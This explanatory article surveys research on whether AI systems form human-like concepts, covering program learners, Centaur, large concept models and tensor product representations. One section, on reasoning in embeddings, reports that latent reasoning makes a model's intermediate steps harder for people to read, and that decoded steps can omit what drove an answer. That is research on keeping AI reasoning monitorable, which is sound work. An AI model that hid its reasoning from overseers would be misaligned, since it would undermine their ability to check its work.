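1. It stores the examples as they are. This already counts as a program, but one that works only for the lists it has seen.
2. It breaks the examples into steps. F[1, 3, 9, 7] becomes [1, 1] followed by F[3, 9, 7], and F[3, 9, 7] becomes [3, 3] followed by F[9, 7].
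3. It lines up the steps and puts variables where they differ. If a list starts with x and continues with y, the output is [x, x] followed by F(y).

The prior for each hypothesis is proportional to √(p_M · p_P), where p_M is the probability of the metaprogram and p_P is the probability of the finished program. This prior favours rules that are both easy to find and easy to state. MPL did much worse when the researchers removed either part.

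With 500,000 search steps per list, both MPL and an older program learner called Fleet matched human performance. With 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many as before. MPL's accuracy on individual rules was closer to people's than Fleet's. Even with 20 steps per list, MPL's learning rate stayed within the human range.

Half of the participants' responses took less than 14.7 seconds. Rule and colleagues estimate that people have time for 30 to 60 steps if each takes half a second to a second, and for 3,000 to 6,000 if each takes 5 to 10 milliseconds. This range rules out the largest search budgets, but it is too wide to give much support to the claim that people search as MPL does.

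The mismatch is clearer on 12 of the 100 rules, for which MPL never produced a correct output. All 12 involve recursion, in which a rule applies itself repeatedly. They include reversing a list, adding up its numbers and finding the largest one. People got well over half of the outputs right on each of these. The researchers had given MPL no suitable operation for 11 of the 12. They had also chosen most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning MPL could do, so its overall match with people is partly a result of the design.

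The study included a language model, Codex, which did about as well as the bottom quarter of people. But Codex was an early model for writing code, and it had one attempt per list, while MPL had thousands of search steps. Current models program far better. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find programs that reproduce people's mistakes on visual puzzles.

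### A neural network that learns to recombine

The argument also assumes that neural networks can't recombine what they know as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection in 1988, and Lake and Baroni set out to answer it in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Lake had also led the work on handwritten characters.

Twenty-five people were taught a small invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. After 14 examples, the participants had to interpret 10 new sentences, some longer than any they had studied.

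The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models. It trained on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with its own randomly generated grammar, so it had to work out what the words meant from the examples in each task rather than memorize their meanings. For the test, the researchers fixed its weights and gave it the same examples as the human participants.

| | People | Network |
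|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers that were longer than any studied | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that translated each word as one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network therefore made the same kinds of mistakes as people, though in different proportions. It learned these mistakes from its training answers, where Lake and Baroni had included them at roughly the rates they had observed in people. A symbolic model given the correct grammar and the same biases predicted people's answers about equally well, with a log-likelihood of −357 against −358 for the network (values closer to zero are better).

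The network did clearly better in a different experiment, in which 29 people guessed what sentences meant without seeing any examples. After training on some participants' guesses, it predicted the other participants' guesses with a log-likelihood of −693, against −1,009 for the symbolic model. The network could learn patterns in people's guesses that the symbolic model's three fixed biases missed.

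This refutes the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to recombine words systematically. On a standard test that requires using the new verb "jump" in unfamiliar combinations, a transformer's error rate was 99% with ordinary training and 0.2% with the special training. But the specially trained network failed every item on tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that the training tasks came from symbolic grammars, so the structure was already in the data. Lake and Baroni agree that the systematic behaviour comes from the data and not from the network's design. They suggest that practice may also make children more systematic, though the network trained on 100,000 artificial grammars, which no child does.

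### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took the neural approach much further. They collected more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote them out as text. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each participant's next response, and named the result Centaur.

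Centaur gave a typical probability of about 64% to the choices made by people whose data it had not seen, compared with 57% for specialized cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, which I derived from the published average log-likelihoods of −0.44, −0.56 and −0.58.) Centaur outperformed the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also did better when the researchers changed a familiar task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or gave participants three options where the most similar training task had two.

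Critics doubt that Centaur makes these predictions by understanding the tasks. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still outperformed the cognitive models when they removed crucial information from the instructions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four. Given only the sequence of past choices, it beat them on two.

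This is good evidence that Centaur relies heavily on patterns in people's earlier choices, but weaker evidence that it ignores the task, because its predictions got significantly worse under every change. The result of the instruction to choose J is also hard to interpret. As *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) points out, the instruction contradicts the task but removes no information, and the people whose choices Centaur was predicting never received it.

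A harder test is to use the model to generate all the choices in an experiment. Suppose someone chooses slot machine A for 55 rounds, realizes that it has stopped paying, and chooses B for the next 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, starting with A, it will choose A in every round.

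Binz and colleagues agree that this is a stronger test, and report that Centaur passed it in three kinds of experiment. In one, the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and know how many rounds remain. Centaur averaged 54.1 and people averaged 52.8, and they explored the less familiar machine to a similar extent.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) got a different result on the same task. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. The two groups analysed exploration differently, which may explain the conflict, but the result remains in doubt. In a task where the better machine changed halfway through, some runs of Centaur never switched. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning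 correct ones.

Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. *Science* magazine's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025) describes tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that even a model without these faults might explain nothing, since predicting behavior isn't the same as explaining it.

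### Predicting people and working as they do

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy", which is concluding that a machine and a person use the same process because they give the same answers. Harnad's thermostat illustrates why this doesn't follow. Centaur's training rewarded it only for matching people's responses, so we would expect a good match whatever happens inside it.

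Binz and colleagues also found that people took longer to respond when Centaur was less certain what they would choose, and that its uncertainty accounted for response times better than that of the cognitive models did. Centaur's internal activations also predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that language models not trained on human choices could match brain activity similarly well. When given information about one of the tasks, a standard test of how people plan, such models also predicted choices about as well as Centaur.

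The same caution applies to models that use programs. Judges who can't tell a machine's drawings from a person's are comparing outputs, and so is a researcher who finds that MPL and people learn the same number of rules. The films of characters being drawn are better evidence because they show some of the process, and judges found the machine easier to spot in them. An advantage of programs is that researchers can read them, so they can state exactly a model's hypothesis about a mental process and design an experiment to test it.

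Centaur's creators and critics disagree less about what it explains than the dispute suggests. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early draft of the Centaur paper presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version was more modest. The published version presents Centaur as a tool for finding a unified theory and leaves the theory itself as the next step.

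In an example from Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formal model did not. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.

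So the researchers replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. This reduced the model's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a standard measure of fit that penalizes complexity, where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. They had used Centaur to find a rule that was short enough to read and predicted people's behavior as well as Centaur did.

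## The case for language models that predict ideas instead of words

Centaur predicts text one token at a time, as nearly all language models do. People explaining something usually know their next point before they choose the words for it. Some researchers have therefore built concept-level language models, which predict units larger than a token and choose the wording afterwards.

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *Large Concept Models* for a system they developed at Meta. They describe a researcher preparing a fifteen-minute talk, who outlines the ideas and their order rather than writing out every word. If she gives the talk again, perhaps in another language, she expresses the same ideas in different words. Barrault and colleagues argue that language models lack this explicit planning at several levels of abstraction, and that building a higher level into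 a model's design should make its long texts more coherent.

This is mainly an argument that the machine would produce text by the same process people use. The comparison is incomplete, because the researcher outlines the whole talk before she starts, whereas a model that predicts the next idea from the previous ones still goes through the text in order, only in longer steps. Barrault and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary language models may learn a hierarchy of ideas implicitly, so experiments would have to test whether an explicit one works better.

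### How a Large Concept Model writes a sentence

Barrault and colleagues define a concept as an abstract idea that cannot be divided further, but in practice they treat each sentence as one concept. In the usual sense of the word, "The cat chased the dog" contains at least the concepts "cat", "dog" and "chase", so their model predicts something closer to a complete thought.

The system works in four steps:

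1. Software splits a text into sentences and cuts very long ones into shorter pieces.
2. SONAR, an existing sentence encoder, turns each sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. The Large Concept Model, which is a transformer, takes the embeddings so far and predicts the embedding of the next sentence.
4. SONAR's decoder turns that embedding into words, in any of 200 languages.

SONAR's developers trained it largely on translation. The encoder had to compress a sentence into one embedding, and the decoder had to produce the sentence in another language from that embedding. This favours embeddings that preserve a sentence's meaning regardless of its language. Barrault and colleagues left SONAR unchanged and trained only the model in step 3.

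That step is harder than predicting a token, because an ordinary language model gives a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, but nobody can list every possible sentence. The researchers tried three solutions.

The simplest was regression, which minimizes the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. Suppose a story is equally likely to continue with "She took the train" or "She stayed at home", and that their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Predicting either sentence gives an average squared error of 1, because the error is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. Predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives an error of 0.5 every time. A model trained by regression therefore learns to predict the midpoint, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

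Diffusion, a method borrowed from image generators, lets the model produce one possible continuation instead of an average of several. The model starts with random numbers and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by the earlier sentences. Different starting numbers can lead to different sentences.

The last solution was quantization, which replaces an embedding with a series of codes drawn from 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. The first code gives a rough approximation of the embedding and each later code adds a correction, so the model can choose codes one by one, much as it would choose tokens.

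Barrault and colleagues trained versions with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and had them write short stories. For comparison, they trained a token-based model of similar size on the same data. The table shows the more coherent of the two diffusion versions and the more coherent of the two quantization versions. ROUGE-L measures how much of a story's wording matches a reference story.

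| Model | Coherence (0 to 1) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.48 | 23.7 |
| Quantization | 0.85 | 30.9 |
| Diffusion | 0.97 | 33.4 |
| Token-based model | 0.98 | 34.9 |

In a separate test of single predictions, regression came closest to the real embeddings on all four sets of texts. It also wrote the least coherent stories, which suggests that it was averaging. Diffusion did nearly as well as the token-based model.

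### What the larger model could do

The team then trained a diffusion model with seven billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences. They compared its summaries of news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum collections with those of token-based models of similar size. Automatic graders scored the summaries on fluency and on whether they captured the main ideas.

| Measure | Large Concept Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written summaries |
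|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail: ROUGE-L | 36.5 | 35.0 | – |
| CNN/Daily Mail: fluency | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: main ideas | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| XSum: ROUGE-L | 23.7 | 20.4 | – |
| XSum: fluency | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| XSum: main ideas | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The Large Concept Model's wording was closer to the human summaries than Llama's, but it scored lower on fluency and main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the graders may be biased towards text by ordinary language models, since the human summaries often got low scores too. That could explain part of the fluency gap on CNN/Daily Mail, though the human summaries scored higher than the Large Concept Model's there too. It can't explain the gap on XSum, where the human summaries scored 0.99 and the Large Concept Model's 0.68. The Large Concept Model also scored lowest on main ideas of the five models tested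 on both collections, although a model that works with ideas should be especially good at capturing the main ones.

The model's best results were in languages other than English. Although the team trained it only on English, it could summarize articles in dozens of languages. On the six that both models officially supported, it averaged a ROUGE-L score of 20.2, against 19.7 for Llama. This ability depends on SONAR, which had already been trained on 200 languages, but it is still an advantage of separating ideas from wording, much as a bilingual person can learn something in one language and explain it in another.

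The most direct test of the argument about the talk was a smaller planning experiment, in which the team trained a model to predict a short description of each paragraph before writing it. On a 0-to-5 scale, its texts averaged 2.82 for coherence, compared with 2.74 for a model without plans. The difference was statistically significant but very small.

None of these experiments tested whether the model relates ideas as people do. The use of SONAR is only weak evidence that it does. SONAR is good at recognizing sentences with the same meaning, but Barrault and colleagues warn that its training does not guarantee sensible distances between sentences that are only loosely related. Those distances matter because human understanding of concepts includes degrees of similarity, such as knowing that a robin has more in common with a penguin than with a teapot.

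SONAR embeddings can also be fragile, so a small change to the numbers can produce a sentence with a different meaning. Long sentences and ones containing links, references or numbers are especially vulnerable. The team concluded that their design was still far from matching the leading models of 2024, which are now obsolete.

### Other ways to predict or remember sentences

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) kept SONAR but changed how the model learns. The model predicts one embedding, and SONAR's decoder uses it to assign a probability to each token of the real next sentence. Training adjusts the model to make those tokens more probable. The predicted embedding no longer has to match a particular one, as long as it leads to the right words. The model also doesn't need the slow diffusion process.

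The researchers trained several kinds of model on simple children's stories and had GPT-4o grade new stories from each. For coherence, an ordinary token-based model scored 8.1, the largest SONAR-LLM 6.0, Meta's diffusion design 2.9 and Meta's regression design 1.3. Bringing token prediction back into the training therefore made the sentence-level model much better, though it still scored below the model that predicts only tokens.

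SONAR-LLM should take less compute to run than a token-based model once a text exceeds about 4,096 tokens. This theoretical estimate assumes an average of 60 tokens per sentence. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) used Wikipedia articles for its own model, and their sentences averaged about 25 tokens. With shorter sentences, SONAR-LLM has to predict more of them, so a text would have to be longer before SONAR-LLM took less compute.

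Borazjanizadeh and McClelland start from the observation that people soon forget the exact words of a sentence but remember what it described. Their model, Thought Gestalt, still writes one token at a time, but it stores each finished sentence as a single embedding. When it writes a new sentence, it can use up to 40 of these embeddings but not the words of earlier sentences. During training, errors in later sentences lead to adjustments in how the model stores earlier ones.

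GPT-2 would need an estimated 5–8% more training data, or 33–42% more parameters, to predict text as well as the model that stores sentences. The benefit shrank when the model stored chunks of a fixed length instead. This supports the idea that sentences are useful units, because a benefit from compression alone would not have shrunk.

They also tested an ability closer to understanding, which is inferring "B is A" after learning "A is B". Language models often fail at this, a problem known as the reversal curse. A person who learns that Tom is Sam's father can say who has a son called Sam without being taught that separately. In tests on father–son relations, Thought Gestalt improved at the reversed direction much faster than GPT-2. However, all the models were tiny, with at most about 85 million parameters outside their vocabularies. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland blame such failures on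 token-based training, although *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports human-like concepts in models trained only to predict the next token.

### When a concept is four tokens long

Other designs replace sentences with much shorter units that the model learns. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a "concept" is a code that stands for four consecutive tokens. If every word were one token, "The cat chased the dog across the wet lawn" would begin with the chunks "The cat chased the" and "dog across the wet", neither of which people would recognize as a concept.

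The network averages its internal numbers for the four tokens and divides the result into segments. It matches each segment to the closest entry in a small codebook learned during training. It then predicts the next chunk as a weighted mixture of codebook entries and uses that prediction to help choose the next tokens. In experiments with GPT-2 designs, this method needed 76% of the training tokens or 63% of the parameters to match the largest ordinary model. Adding it to an existing eight-billion-parameter model raised that model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.4 points.

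Much of the benefit may come from processing text in chunks rather than from predicting the codes. Liu and colleagues also tested ContextLM, which uses chunks but has no separate objective for predicting them. At the largest GPT-2 size, average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) was 29.7 for the ordinary model, 26.4 with code prediction and 25.9 for ContextLM.

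*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest system of this kind, an 8.9-billion-parameter model trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. After the main stage of training, it averaged 2.45 points higher on benchmarks than OLMo-3-7B, the ordinary language model on which its developers based it. After a second stage, the lead was 0.59 points. But the new model also had more parameters. When the developers enlarged the ordinary model to the same size, the new design had a slightly higher training loss but used 85% as much computation, so its main benefit is efficiency.

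This model has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each, which allow 128³² (about 3 × 10⁶⁷) combinations, too many for anyone to name them all. The model also predicts mixtures of entries rather than single ones. The codes might still group phrases as people would, but lower training loss and higher benchmark scores don't show that they do.

The model in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* learns where to divide text into units instead of using fixed chunks, so it can use less computation on predictable stretches and more on difficult ones. It scored 2.69% higher on average across 12 benchmarks while using about 34% less computation to run.

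The training gives little reason to expect learned boundaries to fall where people would put them. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) describes a successor, ConceptMoE, which places its boundaries to compress the text by a target amount. The paper's newer model can work at several levels of compression, so the number of "concepts" in a paragraph depends partly on how much computation someone wants to use.

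### Accepting different words for the same concept

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, use "concept" in a more familiar sense. They treat "mom", "mommy" and "mother" as forms of one concept, MOTHER. Ordinary training counts "mom" as a mistake if the original text has "mother", even when both make sense. This may teach a model to give too much weight to exact wording.

A simple way to avoid the penalty would be to add up the probabilities of all the words for a concept. Suppose the original word is "mother" and the model gives "mother" a probability of 0.3, "mom" 0.4 and "mommy" 0.1. The usual loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If any of the three words counts as correct, the loss falls to −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Training then does much less to change a prediction that was already sensible.

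Iyer and colleagues tried several ways of including concepts in training. They report lower perplexity, better results on various language benchmarks and fewer problems with unfamiliar kinds of text. They take this to suggest that the method brings models closer to human abstractions. That is plausible, because people would recognize the groups, but better predictions are only indirect evidence, since a model could predict text better without relating mothers to fathers or children as people do.

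Grouping words by meaning also loses differences in how people use them. "Mommy" suggests that a child is speaking, while a birth certificate would say "mother". A model needs to learn these differences to write naturally, so this kind of training can supplement token prediction more easily than replace it.

### Reading a chain of embeddings

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text may not fully reflect how the model reached its answer, but people can at least read it and look for mistakes. If the model reasons in embeddings instead, the intermediate steps are lists of numbers that people have to decode before they can read them, and the decoder may leave something out.

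There are reasons to accept this drawback. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) notes that written reasoning is often redundant and that embeddings let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once. Readable reasoning is also already becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

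In *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) measured what a model gains and loses by reasoning in embeddings. They adapted GPT-2, a model trained to predict tokens, to predict an embedding for each sentence of its reasoning. It could pass each embedding directly to the next step and produce words only for the answer. The table compares a version of this model with one that wrote out every step.

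| Task | Accuracy with written steps | Accuracy with embeddings | Computation, relative to written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.5% | 81.6% | 70% |
| Common sense | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38% |
| School mathematics | 43.4% | 38.3% | 59% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 84.3% | 80.8% | 49% |

The embeddings cut computation by about half on average, with some loss of accuracy on mathematics and planning. These were small models, and Hwang and colleagues found that the accuracy gap often grew with larger ones.

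In the version shown, training kept each predicted embedding close to that of a particular sentence. Removing this constraint raised accuracy on the logic task from 81.6% to 92.6%. The researchers think this is because the task rewards keeping track of several possibilities at once. An embedding that represents several possibilities may not translate well into a single sentence, so the most useful steps could also be the hardest to read. On the planning task, however, removing the constraint reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 70.5%.

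Hwang and colleagues built SentenceLens to make the hidden steps easier to follow. It uses the sentence decoder to turn the network's internal numbers at a chosen layer into a sentence. Researchers can use it on the finished embedding for each step or on earlier layers to see how a step develops.

One of their examples is the question of why a hungry person would go fishing, with options that include "have fun" and "catching fish". The decoded steps begin with hunger but then describe fishing as a common outdoor pastime that people do for fun. A reader would expect the model to choose "have fun", but it chose "catching fish". SentenceLens reveals a better reason in the layers leading to the fourth step, where the decoded text describes fish as a source of food. That reason is missing from the finished steps, so someone who read only those would misunderstand the answer.

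Hwang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the decoded reasoning. It was mostly of moderate quality but worse than ordinary written reasoning, especially in logical soundness. Even a fluent and sound sentence might not be a faithful translation, because the next step uses the whole embedding, which may contain information the decoded sentence lacks. This resembles concept leakage in bottleneck models.

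The same model can avoid this problem by turning each embedding into a sentence and encoding that sentence again. The next step receives only the original question and what the words convey. This also makes the model more robust, because small errors in an embedding often disappear when the model converts it to words. When the researchers added random noise, accuracy fell more slowly with this method than when the model passed embeddings on directly.

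But the extra decoding and encoding offset much of the computation that embeddings save. On the block-stacking task, ordinary written reasoning required an average of 58.7 billion arithmetic operations per problem. Passing embeddings on directly required 28.6 billion, and converting every step to words and back required 52.3 billion.

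## The case that ordinary neural networks form human-like concepts by themselves

Most of the systems described so far have a built-in feature for working with concepts, such as a layer of named concepts, a logic program or a unit larger than a token. Supporters of the opposing position think a network needs none of these, because if it learns statistical patterns well enough, it will form concepts and combine them in structured ways. They therefore consider the contrast between meaning and statistical patterns false.

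If a text begins "She left the butter in the hot pan, and a minute later it had", the next word is probably "melted". The same goes for ice in tea, snow on a stove and wax near a fire, and there are far too many such cases to memorize. A network can predict them all more easily if it represents butter, ice, snow and wax as similar in that heat melts them. It then groups words by meaning, even though it was trained only to predict text.

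In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now match much of the behaviour that people have taken as evidence for symbols in the mind, such as producing new sentences and learning from few examples. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 writes, for instance, have a grammatical structure found in no sentence in its training data. People are also less systematic than a symbolic program and, like language models, let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. Lake had earlier led the work on learning handwritten characters as programs, so the argument comes partly from a researcher who has used the symbolic approach himself.

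This weakens the argument that networks can't do what minds do, so minds must use symbols. But the evidence is mostly behavioural, and a network could produce the right behaviour by the wrong method. Experiments on what happens inside the networks provide better evidence.

### From a description to a concept

A word doesn't reliably identify a concept, since "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave language models descriptions and asked for the matching word, like a dictionary in reverse. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both produce "moon".

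The main model was a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict the next token. The descriptions covered 1,854 everyday objects. Each prompt gave examples of a description followed by an arrow and the matching word, then ended with a new description and an arrow. The model gave the right word 79.5% of the time with one example and 89.5% with 24. Examples beyond 24 barely helped.

The researchers also checked whether the model was just looking up descriptions. They included the description they were going to ask about among the examples, but paired it with a wrong label, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word.

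They then took the model's internal vector at the final arrow, just before it produced the word, as its representation of the concept. They studied the overall pattern of similarities among these vectors, such as whether the vector for "moon" was closer to the one for "sun" than to the one for "spoon". This pattern hardly depended on which examples the prompt contained. Its correlation with the pattern from 120 examples was 0.80 with one example in the prompt and 0.97 with 24.

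Xu and colleagues repeated the task with 66 other open models. Those that got more than 70% of the words right had similar patterns, while the weak models' patterns varied. The closer a model's pattern was to that of Llama 3 70B, the better the model did on a range of language and reasoning tests (correlation 0.83). This doesn't show that the shared structure causes the better performance, because bigger models with more training data tend to have both. Xu and colleagues also caution that the models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

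### How well the concepts match people's

The table compares the model's vectors with two older kinds. FastText gives each word one fixed vector. Sense vectors give a word such as "bat" a separate vector for each meaning listed in WordNet, a database of word meanings that people compiled.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
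| Picking the same odd one out as a person | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Assigning objects to the right category | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

The ratings in the first row distinguish similarity from association. Coffee and cups, for example, are associated but not very similar. Older word vectors tend to mix similarity with association, which is one reason they do badly here.

In the odd-one-out test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the one that didn't belong. Guessing would match their choice 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal predictor would match their choice only 67.7% of the time, a limit called the noise ceiling. The language model scored a little over halfway between guessing and this ceiling. It did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

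The comparison with FastText somewhat favors the language model, because the model had a full description of each object and FastText had only the word. The sense vectors, which also benefit from WordNet's information about meanings, came within three percentage points of the language model on the odd-one-out test, but the language model did best on all three tests.

Its vectors also reflected how much things differ on a given feature. To rank animals by size, the researchers subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and measured how far along the resulting direction the other animals fell. They tried 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82, and the weakest result was for the age of clothing.

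Finally, Xu and colleagues used brain scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects. A linear formula based on the language model's vectors predicted activity in many visual areas, especially those that respond to particular categories such as faces or places. In areas that handle the early stages of vision, vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices explained more of the activity. The difference was again largest for colour, as one would expect from a learner that has only read about colours. People blind from birth also have to infer most of what they know about colour, and their knowledge differs markedly from that of sighted people.

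These results count against Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, at least if meaning includes how concepts relate to one another. Xu and colleagues connect the results to conceptual role semantics, a theory that identifies a concept's meaning with its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking. If meaning also requires a link between a concept and the thing it refers to, such as the actual moon, the question remains open. People also wrote the training text, so it already contained human concepts. The experiment shows that a network can recover those concepts from language, but not that it would have formed them without people's help.

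### Why a list of concepts isn't enough

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same average embedding, so a system needs more than the right concepts to tell who chases whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the system must bind each concept to its role in the sentence.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks solve it with tensor product representations. Smolensky, a member of the team, originally proposed these as a way to design networks. The new claim is that ordinary networks arrive at them without being designed to.

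The method treats a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as subject. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The formula for the whole sentence is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. The formula adds the grids for all the pairs. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the total to turn it into the network's own list of numbers.

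In an invented example, let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (1, 1). The example leaves out the verb, because it is the same in both sentences, and also leaves out W and b.

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum of the nouns | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Grid for the subject | rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (3, 0) |
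| Grid for the object | rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) | rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) |
| Sum of the grids | rows (3, 1) and (4, 3) | rows (3, 2) and (4, 1) |

Simple addition gives (3, 4) for both sentences, but the grids differ.

The words can also be recovered. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first gives the subject. For "cats chase dogs", 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, which gives (2, 1), or "cats". For "dogs chase cats", the result is (1, 3), or "dogs". This works because the subtraction turns the subject role (1, 0) into 1 and the object role (1, 1) into 0. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Enyan and McCoy, 2026) describes this step, called unbinding, for the sequence 2, 1, 7, where the fillers are the digits and the roles are first, second and third.

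A network could avoid this by having separate vectors for "cats as subject", "cats as object" and so on. But it would have to learn a vector for every combination of word and position, and what it learned about subjects in general would not help it with a word it had not yet seen as a subject.

### Testing whether networks use this structure

McCoy and colleagues test their hypothesis with a method called DISCOVER, which has three steps:

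1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles that they think the network uses.
2. They train the formula to imitate the network's internal vectors. Training adjusts only the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b.
3. They put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and see whether it still gives the right answers.

The method can fail, because the formula is much more restrictive than a neural network. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, replacing a Q in the first position with a V must change the vector in exactly the same way whatever letters follow.

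The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. For a network that reversed lists, roles that recorded each letter's distance from both ends gave at least 99.98% accuracy in all ten trained copies. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to simple addition, worked badly. But simple addition worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order didn't matter, so the networks evidently represented order when the task required it.

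The team then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked at each model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, because information about the whole sentence might collect there. A separate network learned to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, even when the researchers gave it the formula's vector instead.

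For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. Grammatical roles would have been more human-like, since linguists usually describe sentences as trees of phrases rather than rows of words.

These tests didn't show that the language models themselves use the structure, because a separate network did the reading. So the team replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for the whole input, at every layer, while it did arithmetic, syllogisms, code execution and three kinds of grammatical exercise. The replacements worked best with roles specific to each task, such as "adjective that describes the object" or "second letter in the list x". With these roles, accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

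### Moving an adjective inside a model

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to change one part of a sentence by subtracting one pair and adding another. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked it to rewrite the sentence in the present tense. From the model's internal vectors, they subtracted the contribution of "polite" describing the object and added the contribution of "polite" describing the subject. The model should then write "The polite economists stop the tourists", even though the prompt still described the tourists as polite. Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time.

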